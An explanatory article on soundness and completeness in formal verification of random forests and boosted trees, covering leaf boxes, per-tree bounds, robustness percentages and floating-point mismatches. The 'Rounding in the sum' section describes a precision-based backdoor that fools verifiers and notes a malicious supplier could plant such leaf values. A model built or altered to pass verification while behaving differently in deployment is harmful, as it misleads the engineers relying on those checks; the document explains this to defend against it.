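# Soundness and completeness in the formal verification of random forests and boosted trees

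## What does it mean to verify a tree ensemble?

Formal verification of a tree ensemble tries to prove that a trained model meets a stated requirement on every input in a given region. A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two main kinds, random forests and boosted trees, are common choices for tabular data. Researchers have trained them for tasks such as aircraft collision avoidance and earthquake-hazard prediction, where a wrong output can cause harm. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier, and how useful its answer is depends on two guarantees, soundness and completeness. Both guarantees require exact definitions of the model and the requirement.

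### Trees and leaf boxes

A decision tree passes an input through a series of comparisons. Each internal node compares one feature of the input, such as age or the brightness of a pixel, with a threshold. If the feature's value is at most the threshold, the input goes to the left child, and otherwise to the right. The input ends at a leaf, which holds the tree's output, either a single number or a list of scores, one per class. Some trees compare weighted combinations of features instead. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) excludes these because widely used libraries, such as scikit-learn and CatBoost, normally split on one feature at a time.

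Each split tests one feature, so the path to a leaf is a list of upper or lower bounds on individual features. The inputs that satisfy all of these bounds form a hyperrectangle called the leaf box. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) gives an example in which one leaf box contains everyone with age below 50 and height of at least 200. The leaf boxes of a tree never overlap and together cover the whole input space, so every input reaches exactly one leaf.

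*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes the boxes in a single pass down the tree. The root's box is unbounded in every feature. A split on feature j at threshold η changes only the interval for feature j. If that interval is (l, r], the left child gets (l, min(r, η)] and the right child gets (max(l, η), r]. The running time grows with the number of nodes times the number of features, so the pass is fast even for a large tree.

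Under the half-open interval convention, an input exactly on the threshold goes left, while Devos and colleagues use a strict "less than" and send it right. If a verifier's convention differs from the ensemble's, its proof applies to a slightly different model.

### How an ensemble combines its trees

Random forests and boosted trees differ mostly in training. A random forest trains each tree on its own random resample of the training data, often considering only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees then make somewhat different errors, and averaging cancels some of them. Boosting trains trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier trees (more exactly, to the negative gradient of the loss). The algorithm then adds the new tree to the sum, usually after scaling it down by a constant learning rate.

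After training, both kinds compute a function of the same form. For an ensemble of B trees t₁ to t_B,

f(x) = p( Σᵢ tᵢ(x) ), with the sum running over all B trees,

where p is a fixed post-processing step. For a random forest, p divides by B. For boosted trees that predict a quantity, p does nothing. For boosted trees that predict one of two classes, p is usually the sigmoid function, which turns the sum into a probability. With more classes, each tree or group of trees contributes to one score per class, and p is the softmax, which replaces each score yᵢ by exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ) so that the results are positive and add up to 1. A classifier then applies argmax: it returns the class with the highest score.

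Softmax and division by B both preserve the order of the scores, so a verifier can ignore p and work with the raw sums for any question about the predicted class. In the two-class case, the sigmoid exceeds one half exactly when the sum is positive, and any limit on the probability is equivalent to a limit on the sum. For example, the probability is at most 0.2 exactly when the sum is at most ln(0.25), about −1.39.

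Voting fits the formula too, if each leaf stores a 1 for its highest-scoring class and a 0 for the rest. Leo Breiman's original 2001 random forest used this kind of vote. scikit-learn's implementation, documented in *Ensembles*, averages the trees' class probabilities instead. The two rules can disagree, so a proof for one does not apply to the other. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and three trees give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is about 0.57, so A wins under averaging, but B wins the vote by two trees to one.

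The definition also needs a rule for ties. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, let a classifier return a set of labels when several share the top score. In their example, a forest of 100 trees classified a handwritten 7 correctly, but changing each pixel by at most one brightness level made the scores of 2 and 7 equal. They count this as a successful attack, although it would not be one under a definition that always breaks ties in favour of the larger digit.

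Rounding is the last such detail. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and sums the trees' outputs before dividing by B, to match the libraries they worked with. Dividing each output before summing is mathematically equivalent, but rounding can change the last digits of the result.

The formula does not include tree depth, though depth has a large effect on how much computation verification takes. According to Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, boosted trees typically have a depth of 2 to 10 and get their complexity from the number of trees. Random forests typically rely on deep trees.

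### A small ensemble

Three trees over two features are enough to work through by hand. Both features, x1 and x2, range over [0, 10].

- Tree 1 gives 3 if x1 ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 0 if x1 ≤ 6, and 3 otherwise.
- Tree 3 gives 1 if x2 ≤ 5, and 0 otherwise.

The output f is the plain sum. (Dividing by three would make it an average and would change only the scale.)

Each tree has two leaves, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick one leaf from each. An input can reach such a combination only if the three leaf boxes have a point in common, and a verifier can check that feature by feature: the intervals for x1 must overlap, and so must the intervals for x2. Two of the eight combinations fail. Tree 1 gives 3 only when x1 ≤ 5, Tree 2 gives 3 only when x1 > 6, and no number does both. Those two combinations would have added up to 7 and 6. The other six are reachable:

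| x1 | x2 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 5] | [0, 5] | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| [0, 5] | (5, 10] | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (5, 6] | [0, 5] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 6] | (5, 10] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 10] | [0, 5] | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| (6, 10] | (5, 10] | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The six boxes cover the square without overlapping, and f is constant inside each, because every input in a box reaches the same three leaves. The true maximum of f is therefore 4.

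*Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's first paper on the subject, gives an even smaller example of the same effect. It combines two trees that split a single feature, one at 0 and the other at 5, and three of the four combinations are reachable. Reachable combinations have several names in the literature, including "output configuration" (Devos and colleagues) and "valid tuple" (Chen and colleagues).

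### Regions, properties and counterexamples

An input region X is the set of inputs over which a requirement must hold. It may be the whole domain, a small neighbourhood of one example, or the inputs that satisfy some condition. A safety property requires every input in X to give an output in an allowed set. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside that set. The property holds exactly when no counterexample exists.

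The plainest kind of property is an output limit:

for all x in X: f(x) ≤ c.

Two output limits on the small ensemble, both over the full square, will serve as test cases for verifiers. The first, f ≤ 5, is true. The second, f ≤ 3, is false, and the input x1 = 2, x2 = 2 is a counterexample because its output is 4.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) contains a practical example of an output limit. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of the ground when an earthquake liquefies the soil. Kumar's models predict it from groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (such as a river bank), slope and peak ground acceleration. One requirement is that the models must never predict spreading at a site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres. In the notation above, X is the part of the domain where groundwater depth is over 5 metres,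 and c is 0 because the model predicts spreading when the sum is positive.

Robustness concerns the predicted class around one input x:

for all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i: class(x′) = class(x).

To try this on the small ensemble, let the class be "high" when f > 2 and "low" otherwise, and take ε = 1. The input (3, 3) is robust, because f equals 4 everywhere within distance 1 of it. The input (4.5, 3) is not robust, because its neighbourhood includes (5.5, 3), where f drops to 1.

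As Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out, no classifier that uses more than one class can be robust everywhere, because some inputs always lie right next to the boundary between classes. Researchers therefore check robustness around chosen inputs, usually a test set, and report the share that pass. Definitions vary slightly, so percentages from different papers are not always comparable. Ranzato and Zanella use "stability" for an unchanged class and keep "robustness" for inputs that are also classified correctly. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also require the correct label in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021).

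Monotonicity in a feature j means that raising the feature, with everything else fixed, never lowers the output:

for all x, x′ in X with xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other features equal: f(x) ≤ f(x′).

This property compares two inputs, so a counterexample is a pair. The property fits the general definition if we treat the pair as one longer input and f(x′) − f(x) as the output, which must not be negative. That difference is a sum of trees, half of them with their leaf values negated. Devos and colleagues use the same method for fairness questions, such as whether two people who differ in one attribute can get very different scores. The small ensemble is not monotone in x1, because its output falls by 3 when x1 rises from 5 to 5.5. Its output never increases as x2 rises.

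Some libraries can impose monotonicity during training. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* documents this option. It removes the need to check that one property but does little for others. Kumar trained an XGBoost model with such constraints, and it satisfied monotonicity in ground acceleration but broke a requirement combining two features, that a site more than 2.5 km from a free face and with shaking below 0.35 g must not be classified as a spreading site. The constrained model was also less accurate, at 69.3% against 82.5% for the unconstrained model.

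A proof of any of these properties is only as useful as the property itself. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that robustness and output limits alone are generally not enough to make a system safe, because safety engineers write richer requirements.

### Why testing cannot prove a property

Testing runs the model on a finite sample of inputs. A single failure refutes the property, but passing every test proves nothing about inputs outside the sample. With real-valued features, there are uncountably many such inputs. Digital inputs are finite in number, but there are usually still too many to test them all. For example, each image in MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Letting each pixel change by at most one brightness level gives up to 3⁷⁸⁴ variants of a single image, a number with 375 digits.

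Violations can also lie in very small boxes. On the small ensemble, the property f ≥ 1 fails only where x1 is in (5, 6] and x2 is above 5, which is 5% of the square. Twenty uniformly random inputs would all miss that strip with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If Tree 2 split at 5.001 instead of 6, the strip would shrink to 0.005% of the square, and even 10,000 random inputs would all miss it about 61% of the time. Ordinary training does not prevent thresholds from being that close together.

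The dataset Kumar used has 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, but only four training observations fall in the region with weak shaking and a distant free face, and none of the four shows spreading. A model can be badly wrong in that region with almost no effect on its measured accuracy. The unconstrained XGBoost model was 82.5% accurate but violated all four requirements that Kumar checked.

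Proof is possible because the ensemble's output is constant on each reachable combination of leaves, and there are finitely many combinations. Evaluating one input per combination shows whether the output stays within a given limit for every input in the region. For the small ensemble, six inputs are enough, one from each row of the table. Choosing those six, and knowing that they suffice, requires reading the thresholds inside the trees. For an ensemble of hundreds of trees, the table is usually far too long to write out.

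## What do soundness and completeness each guarantee?

A verifier for a large ensemble has to reason about many inputs at once. Soundness guarantees that it will not report an unsafe model as safe, and completeness guarantees that it will settle every question that has a definite answer.

### Two implications

A verifier takes an ensemble, an input region and a safety property, and returns one of three verdicts: "safe", a counterexample, or "unknown". Soundness and completeness are each an implication between the verdict and whether the ensemble actually satisfies the property throughout the region.

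- Soundness: if the verdict is "safe", the property holds.
- Completeness: if the property holds, the verdict is "safe", and if it fails, the verdict is a counterexample, provided the verifier has enough time and memory.

Soundness does not limit how often a verifier answers "unknown", so a program that always gives that answer is sound but useless. Completeness, as defined here, includes soundness, because a complete verifier must return a counterexample whenever the property fails.

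Some authors use a weaker definition of completeness. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a paper on neural networks, calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" for every true property. A program that always returns "true" meets that definition, so completeness in this sense is of little use without soundness.

| Verdict | Property holds | Property fails |
|---|---|---|
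| "safe" | correct | soundness forbids this |
| counterexample | completeness forbids this | correct |
| "unknown" | completeness forbids this | completeness forbids this |

A tool can wrongly answer "unsafe" only by reporting a false counterexample, and anyone can catch that mistake by running the ensemble on the reported input. A wrong "safe" has no such quick check, which is why soundness matters so much.

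On the small ensemble, the property f ≤ 5 holds. A sound but incomplete verifier that can prove only f ≤ 7 must return "unknown", while a complete one must eventually return "safe". The property f ≤ 3 fails, so neither verifier may return "safe", and the complete one must return a counterexample such as (2, 2).

The two kinds of error have different consequences. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked ten requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Under one of them, if vertical separation is large and the system has just advised a weak left turn, it must either report that the aircraft is clear of conflict or keep advising weak left. If a verifier wrongly passes a model on this requirement, engineers have no reason to look again, and the violation may first show up in flight.

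Failing to prove that a safe model is safe mostly wastes time and money. Engineers can try a slower verifier, retrain the model or discard it, though replacing a good model with a worse one that is easier to verify could also reduce safety. In their 2019 paper, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried to prove that the outputs of several models stay in a plausible range. Fast bounds settled the question for every random forest in a fraction of a second. For boosted trees, the bounds were too loose and the precise method did not scale, so the property remained unproved, although they had found no violation.

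### What "not proved" can mean

Many tools give only two answers, so an "unknown" is easy to mistake for a successful attack. The certification algorithm in Andriushchenko and Hein's *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) adds up the worst case of each tree and returns 1 if the total still favours the correct class and 0 otherwise. The 0 means only that the proof did not go through, so reading it as "this input can be attacked" may raise a false alarm. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes incomplete verifiers as methods that may wrongly report attacks on secure inputs. The property checker inside VoTE, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier, instead returns Pass, Fail or Unsure, and VoTE examines smaller regions when the result is Unsure.

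A complete algorithm can also return "unknown" if it is stopped early. Silva, a complete verifier by Ranzato and Zanella, always reaches a yes or no if time and memory allow. In one experiment with a limit of one second per image, it reported that a forest of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 25 was stable on 43.1% ± 1.5 of the MNIST test set. The ± comes from images on which Silva timed out.

The number of such cases depends on the computer as well as the model. With a limit of 60 seconds per image and a forest of 75 trees of depth 5, VoTE left 84 images unsolved on one core and 95 on 32 cores. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani attribute the increase to interference between the cores. More time could settle these images, but it would not help a sound-only verifier that has already finished its calculation with a bound that is too loose.

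"Complete" has another meaning in abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on descriptions of sets of inputs. Ranzato and Zanella call an abstract function sound if the set it returns covers every possible output, and complete, or exact, if the set also contains nothing else. For example, applying the condition x1 ≤ 5 to the square [0, 10] × [0, 10] gives the box [0, 5] × [0, 10], which is exact. Adding the output intervals of the small ensemble's three trees gives [0, 3] + [0, 3] + [0, 1] = [0, 7], which is not exact, because f takes only the values 0, 1, 3 and 4.

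Silva is a complete verifier even though it uses inexact sums of this kind. Ranzato and Zanella's completeness theorem requires only the splits to be exact, because the algorithm keeps dividing the region when a sum is inconclusive. The theorem applies only to the region the user gives the tool. If the allowed perturbations form a round ball and the user encloses it in a box, Silva will answer correctly for the box, but any counterexample it finds may lie in a corner outside the ball.

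Attack tools use heuristics to search for an input that violates the property. Any input they find is a real counterexample if the search runs the actual model, but a failed search does not prove that no such input exists. Szász and colleagues nevertheless classify such a search as complete but not sound, because a tool that returns "true" whenever it finds nothing will return "true" for every safe input. That is correct under their definition, but definitions vary, so it is worth checking which one an author uses.

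### Reading a robustness percentage

Suppose a verifier checks robustness on 1,000 test inputs. It proves 700 robust, finds counterexamples for 200 and returns "unknown" for 100. Between 70% and 80% of the inputs are therefore robust. The lower limit relies on the verifier being sound, while the upper limit relies only on the 200 counterexamples being real.

A sound-only verifier that proved the same 700 and never looked for counterexamples would give a range of 70% to 100%. An attack tool that found the same 200 counterexamples would give 0% to 80%. Running both would give 70% to 80%, so a narrow range does not always require a complete verifier.

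Counting all the unknowns as failures gives 70%, which is a guaranteed minimum but, as Calzavara and colleagues point out, can be too pessimistic. Leaving them out gives 700/900, or about 78%, which is neither a lower nor an upper limit. It would be a fair estimate only if the unresolved inputs were like the resolved ones, and there is little reason to expect that, because they were harder to verify. The result can be written as 75% ± 5 if readers understand that the ± marks hard limits for these 1,000 inputs, not a confidence interval. Extending the result to future inputs adds a sampling error of nearly 3 percentage points either way.

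Two complete verifiers that finish on the same model and the same property must report the same percentage of inputs that satisfy it. Ranzato and Zanella found gaps of up to 3.6 points between Silva and VoTE. For 50 trees of depth 5, Silva reported 17.8% and VoTE reported 14.2%. They could not explain the gaps. They had trained the two forests with the same settings, but the forests were not identical. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani later ran both tools on the same models. Whenever the tools solved the same number of images, they reported the same number of robust ones. This suggests, but does not prove, that the earlier gaps came from the models or the set-up.

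### Comparisons in 32 and 64 bits

A verifier reads a mathematical function from a model file and proves properties of that function. The deployed model, however, is a program that computes with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the mathematical function and practically sound if they hold for the running program. In a tree ensemble, the function and the program can differ in the comparisons at the splits and in the sum of the leaf values.

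The number 0.1 has no exact binary form. The nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, and the nearest 64-bit number is much closer to 0.1. Suppose a tree sends an input left if it is strictly less than the 32-bit version of 0.1. The 64-bit version is smaller than this threshold, so a program that compares the two directly sends it left, while a program that first converts the input to 32 bits sends it right because the two are then equal.

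With "less than or equal" splits, the problem arises when the threshold is rounded down instead of up. The documentation for tidypredict, a package that turns trained models into R formulas and database queries, gives a real example in *Float precision at split boundaries*. A training value of 6.226 was stored as a threshold of 6.2259998. In 64-bit arithmetic, an input of 6.226 is above that threshold. The original software rounds the input too, so the two numbers are equal and the input takes the other branch. Continuous measurements seldom land exactly on a threshold.

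Some libraries mix precisions. *Float, double with ONNX* (2019) describes how scikit-learn compares 32-bit features with 64-bit thresholds, whereas ONNX, an open format for exchanging models, assumed that both had the same type. Converting the thresholds to 32 bits makes the types match but can change the result of a comparison. *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* tests this conversion on a grid of 40,000 pairs of numbers, all within 0.0000004 of 1, and the result disagrees with scikit-learn on 5.75% of them. (The rate on real data depends on where the thresholds lie.) Rounding each threshold down to the nearest 32-bit number removes every disagreement on the grid, because no 32-bit input can lie between the original threshold and the rounded one. A verifier for scikit-learn models could use the same rule.

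Taking a wrong branch can change a tree's output a great deal, because the output jumps at each threshold. In ONNX's *Issues when switching to float*, the predictions of a regression tree built to fail changed by up to 191 after conversion. Using consistent number types in the steps before the tree reduced the largest difference to about 0.00002. More ordinary models change far less. In *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies*, the largest differences for five tree-based regressors after a 32-bit conversion range from about 0.0001 to 0.0014.

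Conversion can also move an input out of the region the verifier checked. If the proof covers x ≤ 0.1 and the program converts 0.1 to 32 bits, the trees receive 0.1000000015. Widening the region to the next 32-bit number on each side ensures that it includes the converted inputs.

### Boundaries and ties

Some differences arise even in exact arithmetic. One example is the point (5.5, 3) in the small ensemble, with ε = 0.5 and the class "high" when f > 2. For x1 above 5 and up to 6, f is 1 and the class is "low". At exactly x1 = 5, Tree 1 contributes 3, f is 4 and the class is "high", so (5, 3) is a counterexample. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2021 definition of robustness allows only perturbations strictly smaller than ε, so under that definition (5.5, 3) is robust. If the ensemble used strict splits, the class at (5, 3) would be "low", but x1 = 6 would go right in Tree 2 and (6, 3) would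 be the counterexample.

The cautious solution is to follow both branches whenever the region touches a threshold, as Andriushchenko and Hein's algorithm does. Its "safe" verdicts then hold for both strict and non-strict splits, but it returns a few more "unknown" verdicts. Calzavara and colleagues correct a related error in Chen and colleagues' distance formula for single trees. Moving an input x from below a leaf interval (l, r] by a distance of l − x brings it only to l, which the interval excludes, so it has to move one floating-point step further. The uncorrected formula errs on the cautious side, since it can only slightly underestimate the distance to a leaf.

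Ties between classes need the same care. Ranzato and Zanella count a tie as an attack, so a proof means the original class wins outright, and it holds under any tie-breaking rule. Szász and colleagues treat a tie as safe, so an input can satisfy their definition and still change class if the deployed program breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered class. Rounding can also turn a narrow loss into a tie. Calzavara and colleagues avoid ties by using two classes, majority voting and an odd number of trees.

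### Rounding in the sum

The result of floating-point addition depends on the order in which the terms are added. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so only the second sum stays within an output limit of 0.6. Programs that add in parallel may use a different order from one run to the next.

Many verifiers try to handle rounding with interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always contains the exact sum, but it can miss a value that the deployed program computes in a different order. To exploit this gap, they gave a digit-recognition network hidden components that computed sums such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. One altered network was 98.11% accurate in one precision and 0.11% accurate in the other. All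 ten verifier configurations they tested missed both the attack based on precision and the hardest of three attacks based on the order of addition.

These experiments used neural networks, but the trick requires only a sum of constants, which a tree ensemble also computes. If three trees contribute 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ for some input, the sum is positive in 64-bit arithmetic and zero in 32-bit, so the predicted class can differ. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such leaf values, but a malicious supplier could write them into the model file.

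For ordinary leaf values, a safety margin deals with the problem. A standard result bounds the 32-bit rounding error of a sum of n numbers, added in any order, by about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 200 trees with leaf values between −1 and 1, that is at most about 0.0024. If a verifier proves f ≤ c − 0.0024, the computed sum is at most c for every order of addition, as long as the program takes the branches that the verifier assumed. However, the verifier will return "unknown" for a property that holds by less than the margin, so it is no longer complete for the deployed model.

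The alternative is to copy the program's arithmetic exactly, including the order, as VoTE tries to do. Szász and colleagues consider this sound if the deployment is deterministic and the verifier follows every detail. The proof then applies only to that software. Capital One's *Pitfalls of Incorrectly Tuned XGBoost Hyperparameters* found that the base score setting (a constant that XGBoost adds to the trees' sum) affected how well one saved model's predictions matched between versions 1.2.0 and 1.3.0. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores values as scaled integers, would remove the dependence on order, because integer addition is exact unless it overflows.

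### Checking a model conversion

A verifier often needs the model in its own file format, and a faulty converter would make it prove something about the wrong model. When Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani compared VoTE with Silva, they checked for this with what they call translation validation. They converted each Silva model to VoTE's format, converted the result back and checked that it matched the original.

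While setting up the check, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani noticed that the two formats store leaves differently. VoTE's leaves hold 64-bit floating-point values, while Silva's hold 32-bit integers, which Silva converts to 64-bit fractions during analysis. They added the same conversion to VoTE's input processing and then found no discrepancies in any model.

A round trip shows that the conversion loses nothing, but not that both tools interpret the file in the same way. If a converter changed every "≤" to "<" and its inverse changed them back, the check would still pass. The collision-avoidance study in the same paper had a similar mismatch. The specification treats the lowest score as the best action, but CatBoost picks the highest, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani negated all the leaf values after training. They then plotted the model's advice against that of the original neural networks to see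 whether the two behaved alike. Running both versions on many inputs, including inputs on the thresholds, is a useful addition to the round trip.

### Who checks the verifier?

Most research on floating-point soundness concerns neural networks. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims, and networks that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found only a few papers that took floating-point arithmetic into account. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is a more recent paper that does so.

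There seems to be little comparable work on tree ensembles. Kumar comes close by rounding thresholds and leaf weights to 32 bits and using strict splits, as XGBoost does. But the solver works in exact real arithmetic, so its sum of leaf weights can differ slightly from XGBoost's. It can also return a counterexample with values that 32-bit numbers can't represent exactly, which the deployed model would never receive. Running the model on the counterexample would reveal this.

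Bugs in the verifier are a separate risk. Ranzato and Zanella's theorems cover their algorithm, not the roughly 5,000 lines of C that implement it. For a machine-checked verifier, a program such as Lean or Coq would have checked a proof about the code step by step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification* cites a certifier of this kind for neural networks, but nobody appears to have published one for tree ensembles. The closest work addresses other problems. *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) is a machine-checked proof about learning trees of depth one, and *ZKBoost* (2026) certifies that someone trained an XGBoost model correctly on given data, but not that the model is safe.

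Proof certificates are another option that seems to be missing for tree ensembles. The verifier would output a proof of its verdict that a much simpler program could check. For a "safe" verdict, the certificate could be a list of boxes that cover the input region, with an upper bound on the output in each. The checker would confirm that the boxes leave no gaps and recompute each bound, so users would have to trust only the checker. For a large ensemble, the list could run to millions of boxes.

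## How does a sound-only check work, and why is it simple?

The simplest sound verifier finds the worst leaf of each tree separately and adds their values. The total is quick to compute and never too low, but it can be far too high because the verifier doesn't check whether one input can reach all of those leaves.

### The per-tree bound

Suppose the input region X is a box, in which each feature j ranges over an interval [aⱼ, bⱼ], and the property is the output limit f ≤ c. The verifier takes one tree at a time:

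1. Start at the root.
2. At a split on feature j with threshold η, follow the left branch if aⱼ ≤ η and the right branch if bⱼ > η. If both conditions hold, follow both branches.
3. At each leaf, update the largest value M and the smallest value m found so far in this tree.

After the last tree, the verifier adds the largest values to get U = M₁ + … + M_B and the smallest values to get L = m₁ + … + m_B. If U ≤ c, the verdict is "safe". If L > c, every input in X breaks the limit and is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown".

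For a single tree, M is the exact maximum over X. Features vary independently inside a box, so an input can satisfy all the conditions on a path whenever each feature can satisfy the conditions on it. Any error in M therefore comes from adding the maxima of the individual trees.

The walk visits each node at most once and makes two comparisons there, so the work is at most proportional to the total number of nodes. A tree of depth 8 has at most 511 nodes, and 300 such trees have at most 153,300. The same ensemble has up to 256³⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, a number with 723 digits. For small regions, the walk usually visits far fewer nodes than the ensemble contains, because it skips every branch the region cannot reach. When X is the whole input space, the walk skips nothing, and the version in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2019 paper reads each leaf exactly once.

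This algorithm needs no solver or backtracking, and a basic implementation fits in a few dozen lines. Each tree's result is independent of the others, so several processors can work on different trees at once. The bound is easy to update during boosting because each new tree adds one term. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, use the bound in training for this reason, although they describe it as relatively loose.

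### Why the bound is sound

Take any input x in X and any tree tᵢ. If x goes left at a split, then aⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ η, so the walk goes left there too. If x goes right, then bⱼ ≥ xⱼ > η, so the walk also goes right. The walk therefore visits the leaf that x reaches, and tᵢ(x) ≤ Mᵢ. Adding over all the trees gives

f(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ(x) ≤ Σᵢ Mᵢ = U.

If U ≤ c, then f(x) ≤ c for every x in X, which is what "safe" means. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that f(x) ≥ L.

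The proof requires only that the walk visit every reachable leaf. Visiting an unreachable leaf by mistake can raise U but cannot make it too low.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani prove the result first for one tree and then for an ensemble with a post-processing step p, provided that p is monotonic. Division by the number of trees and the sigmoid are both monotonic. Softmax needs more care because the probability of a class rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise. An upper limit on that probability must therefore be computed from the largest score for the class and the smallest scores for the other classes.

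Ranzato and Zanella prove more generally that if the verifier has a sound description of each tree's possible scores, then adding or averaging those descriptions gives a sound description of the ensemble's scores (Theorem 4.3). The descriptions can be intervals, as here, or more elaborate shapes.

Theorem 4.2 applies this to robustness. The verifier computes a score interval for each class and rules out any class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class. In Ranzato and Zanella's example, four classes have the intervals [4, 6], [0, 2], [5, 7] and [1, 4]. The third class always scores at least 5, which rules out the second and fourth and leaves the first and third. If only the original class is left, the input is robust. A robust input can still fail this test, because a class may not be ruled out even though it never has the highest score.

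This can happen even with a single tree. Suppose the region reaches two leaves, one with scores of 0.60, 0.40 and 0 for classes A, B and C, and the other with 0.38, 0.31 and 0.31. Class A wins at both leaves, but its lowest score is 0.38 and B's highest is 0.40, so the intervals do not rule out B. Subtracting A's score from B's at each leaf before taking bounds gives −0.20 and −0.07. Both are negative, so B cannot beat A anywhere in the region. Chen and colleagues use differences of this kind for boosted trees with several classes. For each rival class, they combine its trees with those for the original class, reverse the signs of one group, and bound the combined sum.

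### Where the bound is loose

On the small ensemble, with the full square as the region, the largest leaf values are 3, 3 and 1, so the bound is U = 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. This immediately proves f ≤ 7, but the check returns "unknown" for both f ≤ 5, which is true, and f ≤ 3, which is false.

The true maximum is 4. The per-tree bound is 6 because it counts a 3 from both Tree 1 and Tree 2, although no input can reach both of those leaves. A hundred copies of each tree would multiply the true maximum and the bound by 100, so the gap between them can grow in proportion to the number of trees.

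Calzavara and colleagues give a similar example with voting. Three trees split the same feature, at 10, 12 and 17. The input has a value of 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering the value to 10 changes the first tree's vote, and raising it above 12 changes the second tree's vote. A check that treats each tree separately counts two changeable votes out of three and returns "unknown". But no value is both at most 10 and above 12, so the attacker can change only one vote at a time and the majority never changes.

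The bound is exact when a single input reaches the largest leaf of every tree. This is more likely in a small region, where many trees have only one reachable leaf. For the input (3, 3) with ε = 1, each of the three small trees has one reachable leaf, so U and L both equal 4 and the robustness proof succeeds immediately.

The kind of ensemble also matters, which may explain why Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's fast bounds proved the output range of random forests but not of boosted trees. A random forest averages its leaf values, so if every leaf value is in the range, the bound is too. The leaves of boosted trees hold corrections that are meant to offset one another, but the per-tree bound adds up the largest corrections, so it can fall outside the range.

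### Merging trees

A verifier can tighten the bound by merging a few trees into one. To merge Trees 1 and 2, it lists their compatible pairs of leaves and adds the values in each pair. The merged tree gives 3 for x1 ≤ 5, 0 for x1 in (5, 6] and 3 for x1 > 6. Its largest value is 3 and Tree 3's is 1, so the bound becomes 3 + 1 = 4. This is the true maximum, and the verifier now reports f ≤ 5 as "safe".

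The bound depends on which trees are merged. Tree 3 splits on x2, so each of its leaves is compatible with every leaf of Tree 1. Merging Trees 1 and 3 gives a largest value of 4, and adding Tree 2's largest value, 3, brings the bound back to 7.

Merging never makes the bound worse, because the largest sum over compatible leaves cannot exceed the sum of the largest leaves. The soundness proof still applies, since the merged boxes cover the region and have one value each. However, merging can greatly increase the number of boxes. Two trees with 256 leaves each can have up to 65,536 compatible pairs of leaves, and four such trees can have up to 4.3 billion compatible combinations. The actual counts are usually far lower, because a small region rules out most leaves and many of the remaining boxes do not overlap.

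### Leaves as a graph

Chen and colleagues organise the merging with a graph. Each leaf that an input in the region can reach becomes a vertex. An edge joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so no edge joins them, and the graph for K trees is therefore called K-partite. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair has an edge.

Each clique with one leaf from every tree is a reachable combination. This relies on a lemma that Chen and colleagues prove: if every two boxes in a collection overlap, then all of them share a point. On a single feature, each box is an interval (l, r]. The interval with the largest left end overlaps every other interval, so every right end must lie beyond that left end, and the values just above that left end belong to all the intervals. The same argument works for each feature. The lemma would fail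 for discs, since three discs can overlap in pairs without having a common point.

The small ensemble's graph has six vertices. An edge joins every pair of leaves from different trees except the two leaves with value 3, which leaves 11 edges. The graph has six triangles, one for each reachable combination.

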